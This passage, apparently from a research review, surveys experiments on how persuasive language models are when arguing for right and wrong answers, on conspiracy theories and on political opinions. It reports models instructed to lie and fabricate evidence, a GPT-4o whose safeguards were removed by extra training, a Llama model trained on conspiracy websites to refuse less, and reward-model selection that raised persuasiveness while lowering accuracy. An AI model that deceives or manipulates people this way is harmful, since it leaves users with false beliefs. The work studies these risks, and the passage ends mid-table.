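| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for right answer | Persuader argues for wrong answer | Persuasion rate, right | Persuasion rate, wrong |
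|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

Claude's arguments for wrong answers cost quiz takers 15.1 points of accuracy and DeepSeek's cost them 17.5, more than either model's arguments for right answers gained. This might suggest that falsehoods are easier to sell. But people working alone already got most questions right, so they had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The persuasion rates allow for this, and by that measure Claude was about twice as effective when it argued for the right answer. (Claude's 88.6% success rate for right answers ought to match the 82.4% accuracy but doesn't. Using the higher figure would widen the gap.)

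The raw changes are still the right way to judge whether a persuader helps. Based on the table, Claude's arguments raise a quiz taker's accuracy only if Claude argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 68%.

### Conviction and its limits

The researchers then looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement. Of five text features the researchers analyzed together, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant part of Claude's lead over humans, about 1.4 of roughly 8 percentage points.

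So conviction may help, but it explains little of the difference. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The analysis also counts words without regard to context, and nobody varied the words at random, so they could reflect something else in Claude's style. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence that conviction matters, because the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded.

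Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question. Agreement fell by about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but showed no statistically significant decline when it argued for the right one. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, and after such an experience overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Sceptical people may have been more likely to have this experience in the first place, but agreement with human persuaders showed no such drop, so people who know enough to recognise when a model is wrong seem to trust it less afterwards.

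### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues directly tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Working alone, participants answered questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with one group and for the wrong answer with another. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in that last conversation.

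| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

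These figures need a baseline, because an unsure person may switch answers without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated this baseline as $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is about 40% for questions people were unsure about and about 3% for questions they were confidently right about.

With feedback, people learned to rely less on the bad adviser, but after four straight errors it still won 61% of the final conversations about uncertain questions. Without feedback, its record made no measurable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser. In the first experiment without feedback, participants rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one but still followed it.

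Trust mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed errors. That is a problem in ordinary use, because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and the consequences of poor advice may take months to appear.

The column for the good adviser is at least as relevant to larger models. In the experiment with participants who were confident and right, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer at the end. Among participants who received feedback, it talked 67% out of a right answer after being right four times, and 21% after being wrong four times. If people learn that a more accurate model is usually right, its rare errors may be more convincing, even if its arguments are no better. The experiment doesn't show whether this would offset the benefit of making fewer errors.

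The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65%. In the final conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 90% of the time when its four earlier answers had all been right, and 55% when only two had been. Human advisers gained little from a good record. The researchers told them which side to argue, so they may not have understood the right answers well enough to explain them.

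Jones and colleagues also compared the transcripts across all four experiments. Advisers who flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to win, even after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Those who appealed to authority were less likely to win, although that link disappeared when the researchers considered all the strategies together. These are correlations, and a model evidently doesn't need flattery to be persuasive, since GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on matched questions.

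### What a false explanation adds

In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. The hint succeeded in 17% of the final trials, compared with 42% for a conversation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using written explanations of news headlines. Each of 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise the rating. About half of the participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

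A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive. They measured how far each rating moved in either direction, and someone who already rates a true headline as probably true can't raise that rating much when an honest explanation agrees. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and it has the same problem as the raw changes in the quiz.

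An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, including people who rated trivia statements. The results for news headlines are safer to rely on, because at least one trivia item has its labels reversed. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange.

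Logically invalid explanations did less than valid ones to make people believe false headlines. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. In one invalid explanation, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an event that an organisation had supposedly announced by saying that the organisation was planning a bus tour. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the organisation had announced the event. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations, so invalid ones could still persuade people that something true was false.

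Readers can check an explanation's logic from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge to check its facts. Learning to spot invalid arguments would therefore help little against a valid argument built on an invented fact, such as the made-up quotations Wen and colleagues found. In the headline study, more reflective participants were not measurably better at resisting deceptive explanations. Participants who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

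In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had models defend the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. The prompt told each model to convince its audience that this answer was "definitely correct". People rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after reading the model's explanation.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
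|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

The groups of raters were probably not comparable, so this is not good evidence that the most capable model misleads people most. People gave their first rating before seeing an explanation, so those ratings shouldn't differ much between models. But they differ by more than any model's explanation changed them, and the GPT-4 group's rating after the explanation is lower than the other two groups' ratings before theirs.

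The wrong answers were also chosen to be only slightly worse than the right ones. In one question, about what the government sometimes has too much of, the options include "trouble" and "control", so a rater who finds "trouble" convincing has hardly acquired a false belief. The study is more informative about what the explanations contained. According to an automatic classifier, about 80–90% of the explanations for the commonsense questions stressed the advantages of the wrong answer over the alternatives, and about 70–80% selected evidence in its favour. Explanations of right answers may well do the same, as the researchers expect, in which case these features wouldn't help a reader tell the two apart.

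In both of these studies, the experimenters made the model defend something false. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model make its own mistakes and varied how persuasive its explanations were meant to be. GPT-4o predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course, and it was right about 70% of the time. It explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and a fourth group of participants saw only the prediction. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether the decision was right.

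The explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the accuracy of people's decisions didn't change significantly. In the worked example of a post-trained model, more misleading answers likewise barely changed readers' overall accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With 40 people in each combination of style and task, the study could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

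### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false persuasion on questions that participants chose. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, 91% of the theories were false, according to an automatic fact-check.

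The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through additional training. The second used standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's checkable claims that the fact-checker rated clearly false.

| | No safeguards | Standard | Standard with accuracy instruction |
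|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the model promoted the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Belief after the model debunked it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Clearly false claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Comparing the first two columns is a rare test of how post-training affects a model's ability to mislead. Removing the safeguards made the model's claims less accurate, including when it was arguing for the truth, but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. One reason is that GPT-4o's standard safeguards almost never stopped it from promoting the theory when told to. The standard model tried to do so in 97% of those conversations, the same rate as the modified one.

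The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. If it had only made the model less forceful, debunking should have become less effective too. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so the comparison isn't randomised, but the difference is large. Promotion still raised belief by 4.6 points, which shows that a model can make a false theory more believable with mostly accurate statements. The shopping assistants studied by Liang and colleagues similarly misled customers with true statements.

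An instruction like this can protect people only if whoever writes the prompt wants to protect them. A refusal built into the model is harder to remove, and GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. That is good evidence of what the model does when asked, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got past the refusal.

The harm was reversible in this setting. In a second conversation after the first two experiments, participants learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims corrected. Their belief then fell below its original level. One participant's estimate of the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. Chatbot users who accept a model's unintended error normally get no such correction.

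Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they thought its arguments were better. They may just have enjoyed having a suspicion they half believed taken seriously. But preference optimisation learns from ratings like these, so a developer who trained on them would be rewarding the misleading conversations.

When participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking greatly improved what they wrote, but promotion had little effect. Changes in private belief may therefore overstate how far a falsehood would spread.

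### Does truth have an advantage?

In the quiz, Claude was about twice as effective when arguing for right answers as for wrong ones. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study, GPT-4o was on average about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, unless it was told to be accurate. Large changes were more common after debunking, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points compared with 7% after promotion.

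The likeliest explanation for the disagreement is how much people knew, or thought they knew, beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was now right. It won 81% of these when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The difference depended heavily on the participant's initial confidence:

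| Participant's initial answer | Model wins at 50% confidence | Model wins at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

In estimates from a fitted model, when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the truth of the adviser's answer made almost no difference to how easily they were persuaded. At 90% confidence, people who had been right were much harder to persuade than people who had been wrong. Confidence based on knowledge seems to give people more to argue back with than misplaced confidence does.

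This fits the other results. Costello and colleagues chose theories that people were unsure about, where truth has little advantage. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the questions right, so many presumably had good reasons for their answers. But the analysis by Jones and colleagues was exploratory, and the wrong answer may also be hard to defend on questions that people are confidently right about.

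Some of truth's advantage comes from the models, because GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the participant was right. Across all the conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the model conceded in 8% of those in which it had to defend a falsehood and in one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. Without these concessions, the overall advantage of truth was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused most of the trouble. If newer models follow instructions more reliably, this protection will probably shrink.

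In the fourth experiment, arguing for the wrong answer reduced human advisers' success more than GPT-5's, though the direct test of this difference was inconclusive. Humans won 65% of the final conversations when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The figures suggest that a capable model can compensate for much of the lack of evidence behind a false position.

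The prompt also affects how much of an advantage truth has. Jones and colleagues gave their models permission to lie, and the models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. A model that can invent evidence for a wrong answer isn't limited by how little real evidence there is. When the model in the conspiracy study was told to be accurate, truth had a clear advantage, with the same model and the same kind of question.

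Instructions to be honest may not protect people from natural errors to the same extent. GPT-4o could follow the accuracy instruction because it could mostly distinguish its false claims from its true ones. A model that has made a genuine mistake can't identify the claim as false, so telling it to be truthful may change little. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, too, GPT-4 did more damage when it received a wrong answer presented as correct than when it received the right answer and instructions to lie.

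### Two advisers instead of one

In the studies described so far, each person faced a single persuader. Adding a second that argues for the opposite answer could change the effect of extra persuasiveness. The long stories in *QuALITY* suit such a test because the judge has to rely on the arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) states its main finding in its title. Two models argue over several rounds, each for one of two answers. The same debate can also be run with the answers swapped, so that a judge's preference for the first speaker doesn't favour one answer.

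A simple invented model shows why one adviser and two could give different results. Suppose the judge starts undecided. An argument for the right answer raises the log-odds that the judge picks it by $T$, and an argument for the wrong answer lowers them by $F$. With one adviser, who is equally likely to defend either answer, the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma(T) + \sigma(-F)}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With two opposing advisers it is $\sigma(T - F)$.

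| | $T$ | $F$ | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less persuasive models | 2 | 1.5 | 53% | 62% |
| More persuasive models | 3 | 2.25 | 52% | 68% |

Making every argument 50% stronger slightly hurts a judge with one adviser, who follows both right and wrong advice more readily. With two advisers, most of the added strength cancels out, leaving a larger difference between the sides. This helps the judge only if the right answer is easier to defend. If the wrong answer were easier to defend, with the values of $T$ and $F$ reversed, accuracy with two advisers would fall from 38% to 32% as the models became more persuasive.

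Someone using an ordinary chatbot gets advice from one model, which normally defends its own answer. They could ask it to argue for the alternative too. The small study by Palod and colleagues gives some reason to think this would help, since people who saw arguments on both sides accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers. But the model wrote both sides in that study, and a model that has made a mistake may not make the best case against its own answer.

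## Political persuasion experiments: model size, post-training and false claims

Few of the experiments described so far show people the output of small and large models with the same post-training, but research on political persuasion does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 19 models, including ten that the researchers trained in the same way at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Opinions about policy are neither right nor wrong, so the study can't give a false acceptance rate. Instead, it measures how far a model moved people's opinions and, separately, how many of its factual claims were false.

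### How the study measured opinions and claims

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran the three experiments online between December 2024 and May 2025. The participants were 42,357 different people, all adults in the UK. The paper's total is 76,977 because many people joined more than one experiment and were counted each time.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts. They used 707 positions, balanced between left and right.

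A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Like $f - b$ in the first section, it leaves out what people would have thought anyway. An effect of 10 means the model moved the average opinion 10 points toward its assigned position, whether through small shifts by most people or large shifts by a few.

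To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with claims above 50 counted as accurate. By this standard, 81% of claims were accurate. A half-true claim can count as accurate, but the main results were similar when the researchers used the average rating instead.

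Two professional fact-checkers also rated the accuracy of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.84). But the researchers had chosen messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, so the correlation would probably be lower for typical messages, most of which fell near the accurate end. GPT-4o also wrote all 198 messages, so the test doesn't show how well it rates claims by other models.

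### What ten times the compute adds

The study measures a model's scale by *effective compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in its training before any post-training. For the models whose details are public, the figures follow a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A small model trained on many tokens can therefore use as much compute as a larger model trained on fewer. For example, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B used nearly the same amount of compute, although the Qwen model has four times as many parameters.

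To separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, the researchers fine-tuned ten publicly available models on the same 100,000 general conversations. The table shows how far eight of them moved opinions in the first experiment.

| Model | Parameters | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 billion | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 billion | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 billion | 7.4 |
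| Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8.7 |

Ten times the compute added 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25) among models with the same post-training, and 1.59 points across all the models in the study. Among models that kept their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, the estimate was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is too imprecise to show whether scale helped. The researchers also had to rely on outside estimates of these models' compute, because the developers don't publish it.

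Larger models seem to argue more convincingly, but each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. The gains may be slowing even faster. Persuasiveness rose by 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but by only 1.0 between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. A flexible curve fitted the uniformly trained models somewhat better than a straight line, though not clearly enough for the researchers to prefer it.

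Earlier work had suggested the same. Three of the same researchers reported diminishing returns to model size in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2025). Dalmiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) as finding that persuasiveness also followed a scaling trend within model families. That comparison probably can't separate the effects of size and training as cleanly as the comparison of ten uniformly trained models can.

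*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that scale may help more in a conversation than in a single message. GPT-4o initially moved opinions by 8.8 points in conversation and by 6.1 points with a 200-word message. A month later, the effects were nearly equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points.

Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than scale does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two are presumably the same size. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be much larger. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it changed, so the 3.5 points can't be attributed to SFT, preference optimisation or any other single method.

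### Imitating successful conversations and selecting replies

In the second experiment, the researchers themselves applied two post-training methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, both of which had already received the general conversational training.

For SFT, the researchers trained each model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For *reward-model selection*, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

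Unlike RLHF and DPO, selection leaves the Llama model's parameters unchanged. It favours high-scoring replies in much the same way, but choosing the best of 12 can make any particular reply at most 12 times as likely as it was before selection.

| Persuasion method | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Llama 3.1 405B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| SFT | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward-model selection | 9.0 | 9.8 |
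| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Selection added 2.3 points on average across the two models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7, so any benefit was small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that selection made the 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's claim that post-training can raise persuasiveness by 51% is also based on this result.

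Selection added 3.0 points for the small model, while having 50 times as many parameters added 1.7 points when neither method was used. In the first experiment, which used a narrower set of issues, the two sizes differed by 3.5 points. The effects of selection and size are therefore at least comparable, but these results don't establish that selection beats a fiftyfold increase in size. Selection is also much cheaper than training a model with 405 billion parameters.

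One possible reason SFT had so little effect is that a conversation's success depends partly on the participant. If someone was ready to change their mind, imitating the model's side of that conversation may teach another model nothing useful. Selection avoids this problem because it compares several replies to the same person at the same moment. The Llama models could also already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so imitation may have had little to add.

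Selection had less effect on models that already had their developers' post-training. In the second experiment, it made no measurable difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the third, where the reward model chose from 20 replies instead of 12, selection added 0.8 points across GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model with smaller differences to choose between.

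Giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, even when the researchers also used such information in training. Changing what the model said to all participants had a larger effect.

### Training changed persuasiveness and accuracy separately

The table shows how each change affected persuasiveness and the share of claims rated accurate. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

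| Change | Models | Effect on opinion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.3* | +4.9 |
| Reward-model selection | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward-model selection, second experiment | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.1* | −1.2* |
| Reward-model selection, third experiment | Both versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +0.8 | −0.3* |
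| OpenAI's newer post-training | GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

SFT made the Llama models more accurate without making them clearly more persuasive. Selection with the reward model, which had learned to predict changes of opinion and was not trained to reward accuracy, made them more persuasive but less accurate. Most of the effect on opinion, however, came with only a slight fall in accuracy.

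The gain from SFT is more surprising, because Gudibande and colleagues found that models imitating ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its factual knowledge. Many of the persuasive conversations were probably with GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than those of the small Llama model. But a model has to answer the particular questions on a knowledge test, while in a political conversation it can choose which facts to mention. The Llama model could therefore become more accurate by imitating GPT-4o's choice of safer claims, without learning any new facts.

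Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more convincing and more factually accurate.

The commercial models did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B with general conversational training. The share for GPT-3.5, an older and much smaller model, was about 13 percentage points lower. Larger models are evidently not always more accurate when developers' post-training differs.

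The 30% figure may not be typical of GPT-4.5. When the model was told to argue with facts, 56% of its claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. With the other strategies, the figures were 70% and 82%. The two experiments used the same issues and took place weeks apart, yet GPT-4.5's results differed between them by as much as the results of some pairs of models. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, are therefore more reliable than any model's rate alone.

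### More claims, and more false ones

Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, and their content presumably matters too. In the third experiment, three other strategies each produced 12 or 13 claims per conversation, roughly three times as many as the basic instruction. One, which stressed that other people agreed with the position, was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. Another, which let the model combine strategies freely, was 1.9 points more persuasive.

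Arguing with facts also made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this strategy, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two, a larger increase than in the share of claims that were inaccurate.

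The researchers then used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations in which the combination of language model, prompt and training should be most persuasive.

| | All conversations | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
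| Share rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

By the same rough multiplication, participants saw about seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations, compared with one in an average conversation. This doesn't show that the false claims made those conversations more persuasive, as AISI notes in its summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?* AISI suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding weaker material.

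The researchers tested in two ways whether false claims directly affect persuasion. They told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, which made it slightly but not significantly less persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, they also found no sign that those with a larger number of inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

Both results support AISI's explanation, but neither is conclusive. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when a model fabricates freely. False claims may also matter more when the position itself is false. A model can usually find true facts on either side of a contested policy, but GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories much less effectively when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate.

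A false claim can leave someone with a false belief even if it adds nothing to the argument. A person might change their mind about a policy because of the accurate facts and still remember the invented one. The researchers didn't ask participants which claims they believed, so we can't say how often this happened.

### Persuasion training in successive stages

Dalmiere and colleagues tested persuasion training on a single model, adding one stage at a time. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that a developer had already modified to refuse requests much less often. They trained it on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally with IPO on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

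Each of the 835 participants, all living in the United States, read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court. They rated their agreement before and after each text. The models personalised their texts using information about the participants, while the control group read neutral texts.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in agreement |
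|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training and persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| Conspiracy training, persuasive SFT and IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT increased the change in agreement by 0.076, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. IPO added only 0.007, which was not significant. The experiment gives only weak evidence about either stage, so it does not clearly contradict the larger study, where SFT had little effect and reward-model selection had a much larger one.

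The study had enough participants to compare all five groups at once, but only 351 of them were in the comparison between SFT and IPO. With that many people, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of IPO if it had added about 0.3 standard deviations, as much as persuasive SFT did. If IPO had added a third as much, the chance would have been about 16%.

The results also imply a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for the effect of IPO, so IPO could have made the model less persuasive or increased its persuasiveness by more than three-quarters as much as persuasive SFT did. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two models were equally persuasive.

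The IPO stage also had little chance to teach the model anything new, because its pairs came from the same arguments the model had just imitated during SFT. The researchers chose training settings by having another language model judge whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive. In the larger study, by contrast, the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The null result therefore applies to this use of IPO and is weak evidence about preference optimisation in general.

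The apparent benefit of SFT may also have come mainly from teaching the model to write arguments for given claims, which is what participants read. During the conspiracy stage, the model learned to write a web page from its title, under an instruction to give its opinion truthfully. It learned to argue for a given claim during the persuasion stage, under an instruction to be more persuasive. The Llama models in the larger study could already argue for an assigned position before their persuasion training, which could explain why SFT helped them less.

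Every trained model in the experiment also began with conspiracy training. The researchers included it because the original model still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive. No model received only persuasive SFT, so we can't tell whether persuasive SFT would have the same effect on an ordinary chatbot.

GPT-4's texts were personalised and written to persuade, so it is also puzzling that they were no more persuasive than the neutral texts. Each "neutral" text was a single sentence that stated the position, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." Reading it may have moved some people toward agreement, but it seems a full argument should have moved them more. The researchers couldn't reproduce earlier findings that personalised GPT-4 messages are persuasive, so something about the prompts, topics or texts may have made GPT-4 less persuasive in this study.

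The study also reports that the effect of training depended on people's initial opinions, but its estimates for different initial opinions don't fit its averages. For people with a typical initial opinion, the IPO model was an estimated 0.12 below the SFT model and GPT-4 was an estimated 0.13 above the neutral text, but the overall averages showed little or no difference in either comparison. The averages are the better guide until someone explains the discrepancy. The researchers didn't preregister the study, although they say they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

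The experiment can show which texts changed more minds, but not which contained more falsehoods, because nobody checked their accuracy. A model that had learned from conspiracy websites might well invent evidence, and training on ordinary persuasive arguments could have made this more or less likely.

### From changed opinions to wrong answers

Neither study has correct answers to compare opinions against, so a change of opinion doesn't count as an error. Someone who changes their mind about Supreme Court reform after reading ten accurate facts may be better informed than before, but the change counts equally toward a model's persuasiveness if a made-up statistic caused it.

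The size of the changes is also a poor measure of how often people would accept a wrong factual answer. An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides. People may be harder to argue out of a fact than a political opinion, at least when they know the subject. Jones and colleagues found that people who were confidently right were much harder to persuade than people who were confidently wrong, and there may be no equivalent of knowing the right answer on a political question.

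These experiments can compare models on equal terms because the researchers chose the positions and didn't give the larger models harder ones. The gain of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute is therefore fairly good evidence that larger models argue more persuasively, but it doesn't measure how many more of their mistakes people would believe.

The accuracy results don't fill that gap, because they measure whether a model's claims are true, not whether the answer it defends is right. A model can support a wrong answer using only true statements, as the shopping assistants sometimes did, or support a right one with false statements. The models in these experiments also had to defend whichever position the researchers assigned, whereas in ordinary use a more accurate model defends fewer wrong answers.

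The ten uniformly trained models would suit a more direct test. Researchers could have each one argue for the same wrong answers to factual questions, then compare $f - b$ across models to measure how much more misleading the larger models' arguments are. Repeating the test with reward-model selection would show whether the method that changed political opinions most also makes people believe more errors.

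## Experiments with language models as stand-in readers

Researchers often replace the human reader with a second language model. This costs little, so they can vary the persuader's size, training or instructions and repeat each conversation hundreds of times. They can also test persuasion that would be hard to justify trying on people, such as a con artist's request for money. But a model may accept or reject an argument for reasons that wouldn't affect a person.

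### A reader that sees only part of the story

Hou and colleagues couldn't put a model under time pressure, so they imitated a hurried reader by withholding text. The reader, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, received a QuALITY question with its four options and either a summary of the story, a 2,000-token excerpt or no text. It could ask up to five questions of an assistant, always GPT-4, which had up to 5,000 tokens of the story and an answer marked as correct. The researchers told the assistant to give hints without stating the answer.

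The table shows how often the reader chose the right answer. Each figure comes from 500 trials, except those without an assistant, which come from 100.

| Reader | Text it saw | No assistant | Truthful assistant | Assistant told to lie | Assistant given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
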